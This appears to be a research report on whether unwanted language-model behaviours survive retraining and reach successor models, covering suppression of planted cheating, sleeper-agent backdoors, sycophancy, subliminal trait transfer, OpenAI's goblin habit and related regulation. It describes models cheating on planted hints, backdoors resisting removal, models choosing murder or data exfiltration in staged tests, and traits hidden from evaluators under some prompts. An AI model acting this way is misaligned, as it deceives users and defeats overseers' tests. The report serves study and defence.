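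He and colleagues compared several ways of suppressing these habits. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model good answers to copy. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score better than the group's average. If *r* is an answer's reward, and μ and *d* are the group's mean and standard deviation, the training signal is

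(*r* − μ) / *d*

The paper's own method, PEARL, modifies GRPO. It saves bad answers from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at a random point, and makes the model being trained continue from there. The model is rewarded only for what it writes after the cut, so it practises recovering after it has started to misbehave.

The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The cheating rate is the share of questions the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted wrong option when the hint is there.

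| Method | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Harmful answers after suppression | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 1.0% | Under 2% |

The misbehaving models initially had a cheating rate of 70.3% and a harmful-answer rate of 29.5%. Harmless training on reasoning problems brought some of the cheating back but barely changed the rate of harmful answers.

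A comparison with the original model makes it less clear that these rebounds are the return of a hidden habit. GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint 26.1% of the time before it was taught to cheat, more than twice the 12.4% seen after harmless training. Training on 2,000 examples raised the original model's rate to 70.3%, while the same number left all three suppressed models at 36.3% or less. If the training settings were comparable, the suppressed models learned to cheat less readily than a model that had never learned it, which is the opposite of the result usually sought in a relearning test.

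GRPO was less durable than PEARL even with the same number of answers per prompt, especially after training on a lot of insecure code, so PEARL's advantage doesn't come just from generating more answers. SFT on ready-made recoveries didn't help against renewed cheating, which reached 35.4%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, plain SFT lasted better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples. In that test, the developer knew exactly which hints caused the problem and could supply good answers to prompts that contained them.

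Unlearning by gradient ascent cut Qwen3-4B's cheating to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that had hints.

PEARL's result of under 2% is the best evidence so far that training can remove a broad kind of misbehavior from a model's outputs and keep it from returning. The result comes from eight standard questions, with 48 others as a further check. Dubiński and colleagues found that questions like these can miss misbehavior that appears in a coding context, so a test with their Python prompt would better show whether any remains.

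### Behaviors that washed out easily

Ordinary training can remove some planted behaviors. The replication team also trained three backdoored models, which other researchers had made to study the same problem, on normal helpful answers. This removed the backdoor from all three with minimal damage to their abilities. That makes the original sleeper agents look less typical, though the team didn't report whether those backdoors would return with more training.

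In one of the failures by He and colleagues, GRPO alone had damaged Qwen3-4B, which cheated 74.8% of the time and answered only 25.1% of ordinary questions correctly. After training on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples, the model cheated only 5.2% of the time and its accuracy doubled, although none of the examples taught it to ignore hints. Perhaps it had been copying the planted answers because it could no longer work out its own.

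Good behavior washes out as well. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started from two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less self-interested, and it reduced how often the model chose murder or copied data out in staged scenarios. de la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on generic questions with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. They measured how much of the improvement disappeared:

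share lost = (rate after − rate before) / (original model's rate − rate before)

At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of the improvement, while the other, which was first trained on documents about the philosophy, had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The trained behavior faded even though the new data contained nothing to counter it, which gives some reason to hope that unwanted behaviors will fade too. But the model drifted back towards its earlier behavior, which in this case was worse, rather than becoming neutral. The refusal experiments also suggested that an old behavior can return as the effects of later training weaken.

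Further training does not always affect misbehavior in the same way. *Consistency training* fine-tunes a model on labels chosen to make its answers agree with one another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that two such methods reduced emergent misalignment in 74% to 76% of runs. However, every method tested increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, more often than it reduced it.

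### Sycophancy from pretraining to release

Sycophancy is also the best case for tracing a behavior that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Many researchers attribute it to post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained base model into an assistant, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Huang and Cai tested this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2026), using 741 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from 30 open models.

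In each trial, the model reads a short moral account, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai write the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

chance of switching after disagreement − chance of switching after a neutral remark

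averaged over both planted verdicts. The neutral remark matters a lot. Near the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time without any pressure at all.

Most of the models already yielded before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the amount of yielding jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instructions entered the pretraining data. K2-Horizon yielded from its first saved checkpoint. Apertus was an exception, yielding by 0.10 in the base model and 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 histories, the amount typically changed by only 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others.

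This doesn't quite show that the released models inherited their sycophancy, because post-training might have produced a similar amount in a base model that had none, as it partly did in Apertus. A clean control would need a base model trained without whatever causes sycophancy, and nobody knows exactly what that is.

The picture changes when one asks *which* questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for each released model from earlier checkpoints. They first used how easily the checkpoint switched verdicts without pressure, then added its own pattern of yielding:

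score = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it)

A score of 0 means that the earlier pattern does not help predict the released model, and 1 means that it predicts the released model perfectly. For disagreement on moral questions, base models scored at most 0.15, and siblings (other assistants made from the same base) scored at most 0.44. The released model's own checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98. With the peanut story, for example, disagreement raised one Llama-based model's chance of switching from 12% to 94%, but a sibling's only from 49% to 60%.

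So the general habit mostly existed before post-training, but its details mostly came later, partly because many base models had no settled details to pass on. Even neighboring pretraining checkpoints usually shared little beyond the questions on which they switched answers without pressure.

How much carries over also depends on the kind of training. Five versions of OLMo-3 7B went from the base model to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. When Huang and Cai pooled all types of user pressure, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94 for these versions, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for the two versions that went through supervised fine-tuning.

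The base models' internal signals held a little more information than their answers did. Adding those signals improved the prediction by 0.07 for OLMo-3 7B and by about 0.18 for the related 32-billion-parameter model. As with any probe, this doesn't mean the released models use the information.

### Would retraining only the upper layers fail too?

If *no* possible full retraining could remove a behavior, retraining only the upper layers couldn't either, because full retraining could also have produced any new upper layers *g*′ on top of the old *h*. But a behavior that survives one particular full retraining might not survive retraining of the upper layers alone.

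But an experiment in which a behavior survives shows only that one training run, with its own data and step size, didn't remove it. When every layer can change, training tends to make whichever changes reduce the error fastest, and those may leave the old behavior intact. Freezing the lower layers forces training to make different changes, which sometimes work better. In one image classifier, continued training completely removed recognition of a forgotten category when only the head could change, but only partly removed it when every layer could.

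A developer can also reset the upper layers, which was enough to disable the spam filter's backdoor. None of the language-model experiments above included this step. Resetting half of a large language model would destroy most of its abilities, and rebuilding them would take far more data than a typical fine-tuning run provides.

GPT-2's toxic units show how much the position of the cut could matter. The seven that Lee, Bai and colleagues list are all in the upper half of the model, in layers 12 to 19, counting from 0. Freezing the lower half would leave those units trainable but block many of the small shifts in earlier layers that steered signals around them. Training would then have to change the units themselves or route signals around them using only the upper layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues raise the idea of updating only the late layers but leave it for future work.

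They also suggest that their changes were so small and widely spread because DPO penalizes the new model for straying from the original, which ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't do. In an earlier study they cite, fine-tuning on artificial tasks mostly added a thin "wrapper" in the late layers. Where that happens, full retraining is close to retraining only the upper layers, so if full retraining fails, that is better evidence that upper-layer retraining would fail too.

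The inference is also stronger when the misbehavior survives because of the retraining data, as when no example contains the trigger or resembles the bad context. Results from the most persistent sleeper agent, the 8B model without scratchpad reasoning, suggest that the data can matter more than the number of weights retrained. Retraining every weight worked somewhat better than training an adapter, but neither removed the backdoor. When the team retrained every weight with a larger step size, training on normal answers still had no effect. Training on pirate-style answers cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on a math test by more than a fifth.

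Information retained in the lower layers is a simpler case, since freezing those layers preserves all of it.

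## Traits that reach a successor through its training data

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. They have an existing model produce answers or worked solutions, keep the good ones, and add them to the next model's training data. This text can pass on the older model's traits, so a new model may behave like an old one even if it reuses none of the old one's weights.

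### How GPT models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in the company's models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked to include the word in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this very alarming at the time.

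The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Relative to their numbers, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the others:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

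The instructions explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, this reward tended to score those that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than those that didn't in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand responses with the instructions, they might have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 without them. Most mentions would still have come from responses with the instructions.

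The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI thinks made the mentions even more frequent. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

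In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 began mentioning goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

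OpenAI therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding agent: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026). The instruction suppresses the expression of the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention these creatures.

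Outsiders have found less evidence. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* describes logs posted by a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used the word "goblin" several times in one day. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions supporting evidence from the traffic of LM Arena, a site for comparing models. But its author tested GPT models for about an hour and couldn't get them to mention goblins in basic one-message chats. The habit may have been rare in such chats and more common in long sessions with agents.

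OpenAI seems to have published no goblin figures for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. Those would be the relevant models because they came after the company removed the reward and filtered the data.

### Old weights, old outputs or the same reward

The account leaves open how the habit got from one model to the next. A model might have started from weights that already favored goblins, learned the habit from an earlier model's outputs, or developed it anew because OpenAI trained it with the same reward. OpenAI discusses the reward and the reused outputs but doesn't say which weights each model started from.

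GPT-5.5 is the most informative case. If OpenAI fully retrained its base model, as The Next Web reported, GPT-5.5 can't have inherited its habit of mentioning goblins through GPT-5.4's weights. The habit probably came from the fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found goblin mentions, or from the Nerdy reward, if OpenAI was still using it when it trained GPT-5.5. The models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 may well share a base, so inherited weights could have contributed to the habit in those models.

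OpenAI could separate the first two routes by training four versions of a model without the Nerdy reward. Two would start from the old weights and two from weights without the habit. Within each pair, one would train on the old model's outputs and the other on the same outputs with mentions of creatures removed. If the version that started without the habit mentioned goblins after training on the unfiltered outputs, that would show that the data are enough to pass on the habit. Goblins in the version with old weights and filtered outputs would point to the weights, unless the filtered text still carried the habit in some less obvious way.

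### Traits carried by unrelated text

That last possibility sounds far-fetched, but Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated something like it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Give a model, the teacher, some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
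3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on these requests and responses.
4. Ask the student about animals.

The student often shows a preference for cats too, although the training data from the teacher contains only numbers. Fine-tuning can also give the teacher the trait. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written-out reasoning.

The numbers can carry a trait because whatever makes a model favor cats also slightly changes its other choices, including which number it writes next. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect comes from the few places where teachers with different traits would have written something different next. When researchers left those places out of the training signal, the trait mostly failed to transfer.

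*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Similar traits rise together early in training and become more distinct later.

Abilities can also pass through unrelated text. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) showed this with single words. The teacher was a small Qwen model with extra training in programming. It was given everyday prompts on which the original Qwen was almost equally likely to choose either of two words. On one prompt, the original slightly preferred "tie" to "jacket", by 50.4% to 49.6%, but the teacher chose "jacket". The student, another copy of the original Qwen, was trained on 5,664 of the teacher's choices, none related to code.

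The student model then solved 51.2% of the problems on a programming test, about as many as the teacher. A control trained on the same words paired with the wrong prompts solved 45.9%. The 5.3-point gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.6), but it was positive in all 15 runs of a larger repeat with five separately trained teachers.

### Why a shared base helps

The teacher and the student in these experiments usually start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *m* be a model's preference for one next number over another. Let *g* list how much *m* changes per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's preference then differs from the base model's by about

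*g*·δ

A student trained to copy the teacher moves its own weights along *g*, in proportion to that difference. With a step size η, the step is η(*g*·δ)*g*. Multiplying it by δ shows whether it takes the student towards the teacher or away:

η(*g*·δ)*g* · δ = η(*g*·δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Since δ includes whatever gave the teacher its preference for cats, the student tends to acquire some of that preference too. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for sufficiently small steps.

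In a student with a different base, the same weights have different effects, so the student has its own list, *g*′. The result becomes η(*g*·δ)(*g*′·δ), which can be negative as easily as positive. This fits the early experiments, in which transfer between different base models mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared start is necessary, because the student must already contain the structures that link a bias to a particular pattern of numbers.

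But newer results contradict this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the pretraining text and its order, the model size and the architecture, and found that teacher and student needn't share any of them for a trait to transfer. Traits may transfer more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, since different models process language more similarly. A shared base seems to make transfer more reliable, but a developer can't count on a different base to block it.

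### Ten generations trained on numbers

A trait that survives one round of training on a predecessor's outputs might still fade over several. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked one trait through ten rounds. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples whose answers named the owl, until it named the owl every time someone asked it to choose an animal. This model then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences. The researchers discarded any that contained letters and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers used to train the next one, and so on.

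Each generation passed only numbers to the next, not weights, so unlike the goblin case, this experiment isolates the data route. Every model did start from the same base weights, though, which probably gave the numbers much of their effect. The base had no particular liking for owls and never mentioned them in 300 answers.

Vo and colleagues ran three such lineages and asked each model 20 questions about animals, three times each. Across the three lineages, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth.

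Most of the loss came in the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that the decline slowed. On average, each step up to the fifth generation kept 86% of the previous rate, and each later step kept 93%. Ten generations aren't enough to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero or level off.

#### Silent under a different prompt

The researchers also looked inside the models. Their probe isn't a trained classifier like the earlier ones. It measures how far fine-tuning has shifted a model's internal signals in the direction that owl training shifted the teachers' signals:

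score = *v*·(*h*(model) − *h*(base))

Here *h* is the signals at a given layer, and *v* is the direction of the teachers' average shift, scaled to length 1. When scoring one lineage, Vo and colleagues took *v* from the teachers of the other two, so that a model couldn't score well just by resembling its own teacher. By the tenth generation, the score at layer 24 of 28 was still 57.5% of the teacher's, although owl mentions had fallen to 21.1%.

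All the training had used Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The gap was wider with a different system prompt.

| System prompt | Answers mentioning owls, generation 10 | Questions with a positive probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 38 of 180 | 20 of 20 in every lineage |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | 20 of 20 in every lineage |
| One that tells the model it is ChatGPT | 3 of 180 | 20 of 20 in every lineage |

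A developer who tested these models only with an empty prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. The original teachers still named owls in 75% to 87% of answers under that prompt, so the questions could reveal the trait when it was strong. Vo and colleagues suspect the students had learned to express it only in the context they trained in, as with the misbehavior that returned when a question resembled the bad training data. The trait had also become weaker internally, since the students' probe scores under the empty prompt were only 26% to 29% of the teachers'.

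In a control lineage whose first model had learned nothing about owls, the score was practically zero, so the positive scores aren't just a side effect of training on numbers.

Vo and colleagues then averaged the difference between a tenth-generation student's signals and the base model's, and added it to the signals of an untouched Qwen while it wrote. Under the empty prompt, where the students never mentioned owls, this Qwen mentioned them in 18.9% of answers. The same procedure with the control lineage produced no mentions. So the students' internal shift contained something that can produce the behavior. But the researchers had measured the shift under the default prompt, where it is stronger, and the added signal was nearly as large as the model's own. The students' shift may have been too small under the empty prompt to produce the behavior.

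The probe score was positive at all 28 layers, but adding the teachers' shift to a single layer produced owls only at layers 21 to 28. A trait can therefore be detectable in every layer even if intervening in the lower ones doesn't bring it out.

#### How far the result goes

The experiment covers one harmless trait in one model and counts mentions of owls, which don't always express a preference. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because many of their teachers' outputs passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, though all eight named the owl every time. In a separate lineage whose teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, hardly any training data passed the filter and the trait disappeared. The 21.1% figure therefore describes these three lineages, not what a typical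 teacher would pass on.

The training method may also matter. Every model used a LoRA adapter on the attention weights alone. Vo and colleagues cite one study in which subliminal learning disappeared when training changed all the weights, and another that found it reliably only with adapters like these. But Zhang, Jing and colleagues still measured a gain of 4.7 points in programming when both teacher and student trained every weight, though they were testing an ability rather than a preference and had picked prompts where a tiny change would show.

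Larger adapters didn't help pass the owl trait from teacher to student. When Vo and colleagues tried two, the teachers put owls into most of their number sequences. The filter removed those sequences, which left little to train on, and the students mentioned owls in at most 1.7% of answers.

### Inherited weights compared with copied text

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) compares the two routes more directly, using facts. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained lineages of OPT-125m, a very small language model, on sentences about them. In the runs described here, 30% of each generation's training text stated the current facts, and the previous generation's model wrote the rest. Some lineages restarted from the original OPT weights at every generation, so old knowledge could reach them only through text. Others continued from the previous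 generation's weights and also received the text.

Between generations, Le moved a fixed share of the people to new cities. An outdated answer names a city where the person used to live, so it resembles an unwanted trait that the new data contradict. The table gives averages over generations 6 to 10.

| People who move each generation | Original weights: correct | Original weights: outdated | Inherited weights: correct | Inherited weights: outdated |
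|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on current facts answered 53% to 55% of questions correctly. Models that inherited weights scored higher when nobody moved, because each generation added to the facts learned by the previous one. But when 40% of people moved, these lineages gave more than twice as many outdated answers as lineages that went back to the original weights.

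The inherited weights don't seem to pass on outdated facts in particular, though; they mostly passed on more of everything. Among answers that were right at some point, about 14% were outdated in both kinds of lineage when 10% of people moved. When 40% moved, the shares were 40% and 43%.

Le describes copying through text with a simple formula. If a generation knows a share *q* of the facts, the next one knows

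φ + (1 − φ)·σ·(1 − *u*)·*q*

where φ is the chance that the new human-written text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that a copied fact survives, and *u* is the share that changes. With φ = 0.1, σ = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the next generation knows 46% if nothing changes and about 32% if 40% of the facts do. After fitting φ and σ to the case where nobody moved, Le could predict accuracy in the other cases to within about two points on average, for facts that came up moderately often. The formula worked poorly for inherited weights, where new facts overwrite old ones in place.

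Inherited weights don't always preserve more. In another test, Le trained lineages on summaries of research papers written after OPT's pretraining, again with 30% human text. Le measured how much probability each model gave to rare words in new human text, compared with a model trained only on such text. Models that went back to the original weights gave those words about 1.6 times less probability, while models with inherited weights gave them 2.3 times less and were still getting worse.

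These results are compatible because the two kinds of knowledge came from different sources. OPT had never seen the invented people, so resetting it to its original weights erased everything earlier generations had learned about them, except what was in the training text. But the original OPT already knew many rare words, so resetting restored that knowledge, while inherited weights lost more of it with each round of training on imperfect text.

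If unwanted dispositions work similarly, returning to an older base would remove much of a habit that began in later fine-tuning, unless the new training data brought it back, but it wouldn't remove a habit the base already had. This is an extrapolation from facts, such as a person's address, in a model with 125 million weights, and dispositions may behave differently.

### Which behaviors are hard to change

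*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organization Forethought, discusses what this could mean over many generations of models. It uses the term "direct inertia" for behavior that passes from one language model to the next without anyone choosing it. Besides text produced for training, it considers what people write online about models such as ChatGPT or Claude, which later models may be trained on and imitate. Experiments with writing about misaligned AI found this effect, but later training removed most of it.

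Forethought's tentative view is that developers will overcome this inertia fairly easily when a behavior is narrow and noticeable, because they can create training data to counter it, but that broad attitudes and goals will be harder to change quickly.

Few behaviors are as narrow or as easy to notice as mentioning goblins. Once OpenAI knew the cause, it could remove the reward and search the data for a handful of words. But about four months passed between the first clear sign and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and by then the next model was already in training. A habit that would be easy to train away can therefore still reach the next model if the developer understands it too late.

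A filter has much less to search for when the trait is a broad attitude rather than a narrow habit. Forethought cites experiments in which a teacher model wrote answers with a positive sentiment towards some target, and other language models removed the answers that revealed the sentiment. The student model still picked it up, even when the filtering models were given the target. Sycophancy could be similarly hard to filter, since an answer that yields to the user may look like an ordinary polite reply. But no experiment here compares a narrow habit with a broad attitude over several generations, and the only trait that Vo and colleagues followed for ten generations was a fondness for owls.

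## Checks for a model built on inherited weights

OpenAI traced the goblins to their source only after it had begun training the next model. A developer that reuses old weights can look for inherited habits earlier, but current rules give it little reason to. Those rules depend mainly on how much computing a model took and how capable it is, and little on where its weights came from.

### What current rules require

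The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can follow a voluntary code to show that it meets these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety part in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which allows lighter treatment of a "similarly safe or safer model". The company picks a reference model, which can be one of its own, and must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

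1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk.
3. There are "no known differences" between the models that would materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

Shared weights make all three conditions easier to meet, although none of the conditions requires them. A successor usually has its predecessor's design and often has similar scores. An inherited flaw isn't a difference between the two models. The reference model must itself be acceptable, so a serious known flaw should rule it out, but an unknown one won't. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment.

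Companies save a fair amount of work this way. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they don't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. That version would be especially useful for finding behavior that later training has only suppressed. Companies can also claim an exemption from independent evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

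The Code does require a company to act on a newer model if its reference model loses its safe status. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. The Code also includes the start of a good test plan for models that get the full assessment. For example, evaluators must test safeguards against fine-tuning attacks and should have access to a model's internal signals where appropriate. But the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

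A successor made by the same company may not count as a new model. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats all of a company's work after the large pretraining run as part of "the same model's lifecycle". If OpenAI built GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 on one base, they would be one model for this purpose. The company must keep assessing the risks throughout that lifecycle, so in principle reusing a base does not change this duty. Reuse might affect the deadline, because companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Read literally, that extension could cover a new successor built on such a model, but a regulator might well reject that reading.

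The rules are much lighter when a different company does the retraining, because that company takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others.

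Behavior can change with far less computation than a third of pretraining. Lee and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B with 100 examples. If each had 500 tokens, one pass would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Meta pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and a third of that computation is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, a hundred million times as much.

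The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high so that most developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Even above the threshold, a developer who modifies a model has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original was one of the most advanced models, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

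In California, as in the EU, reusing old weights can bring a model under more scrutiny. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later training the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does.

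The law has been in effect since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The report doesn't have to name the model's predecessor or list the predecessor's failures. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so that definition wouldn't cover most habits a model might inherit.

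Companies' frameworks have mostly tied new evaluations to gains in capability. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the thresholds at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers updated and distilled models if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. A successor that kept its predecessor's unwanted behaviors but was no more capable might not trigger a new evaluation under any of the three.

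Anthropic has reorganized its policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a long section on risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes when such a report needs extra oversight under an earlier version. Under that version, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how much risk the model adds at the margin. An independent reviewer must examine the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Neither condition depends on whether the model reuses old weights.

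A developer who wants to test specifically for inheritance therefore needs a separate plan. Four checks would cover most of what the experiments suggest, starting with the one that requires the fewest resources.

### A record of what the successor reused

The developer should write down, while building the successor:

- the exact predecessor, and the models it came from in turn
- which layers the developer copied, froze, reset or retrained, including the embeddings and any code that defines the network's structure
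- which training data earlier models wrote, and which model wrote each part
- which reward models and scoring rules were also used for earlier models
- the predecessor's known failures, with the prompts that produced them and the training stage at which they first appeared

Most of this information takes almost no effort to record if the training software saves it automatically. A file's hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, identifies the predecessor. Separate hashes for each layer show whether the layers meant to be frozen stayed the same.

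The record helps a developer decide which models to test for a bad behavior, though it doesn't detect the behavior itself. Once OpenAI found that the Nerdy reward favored goblins, for instance, it could have used a record like this to find and test every model trained with that reward or on the outputs of such a model. Knowing the training stage of each failure also helps the developer choose an older checkpoint as the base for a clean control.

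The record can't include failures that nobody has noticed, and it is only as good as the records of earlier developers. For many public models, no such records exist. A buyer who can reach a model only through a chat window or an API can still do some checking. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, proposes an eight-part audit for this situation, which begins by asking the seller for the base model, the license and the training cutoff, then comparing the answers with public files. (Câmara founded a company that develops language models, partly as an alternative to fine-tuning other companies' models.)

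A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can be another clue to its origin. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its predecessor's tokenizer because changing it means relearning the input layer. Câmara compared how many tokens the same document needs in different languages. Amharic took 3.8 times as many tokens as English with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, 7.7 times as many with DeepSeek-V3's and 8.3 times as many with Mistral 7B's. If the provider of a supposedly original model bills users for 3.8 times as many tokens for a document in Amharic as for the same document in English, the model may well descend from Qwen. This is far from proof, since anyone can train a new model from random weights with a public tokenizer.

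### Rerunning the predecessor's failures

Next, the developer runs the prompts that exposed each known failure on the predecessor, the successor and a clean control. The test works only if the predecessor fails. Lee and colleagues left a Mistral model out of their refusal study for a similar reason. It refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any attack, so a drop would have shown very little.

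The developer then varies the prompts, because misbehavior may appear only when the context resembles the old training data, and a few standard questions could miss it. Useful variations include the system prompt, the subject, the answer format, the conversation length and whether the model is chatting or working as an agent. Five system prompts, four subjects and two settings make 40 combinations. At 300 trials each, that is 12,000 trials per model.

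The cost depends mostly on the kind of trial. At $10 per million tokens, all 12,000 trials would cost $120 if each were a short chat of 1,000 tokens. If each were an agent task costing $2, they would cost $24,000, and the developer might run only the most worrying combinations in full.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests by searching for standard refusal phrases and by running a safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, or about 11%. In most of those cases, the classifier rated the answer safe even though it contained no standard refusal phrase. A developer who scores the predecessor one way and the successor another could easily mistake the change of method for a change in behavior. Using both scorers on every model and reading a sample of the disagreements would help prevent this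 mistake.

Rerunning cases where the old model failed finds an inherited habit when someone already knows about the habit and can guess roughly where it appears. This test will miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, however many trials the developer runs.

### What zero failures can show

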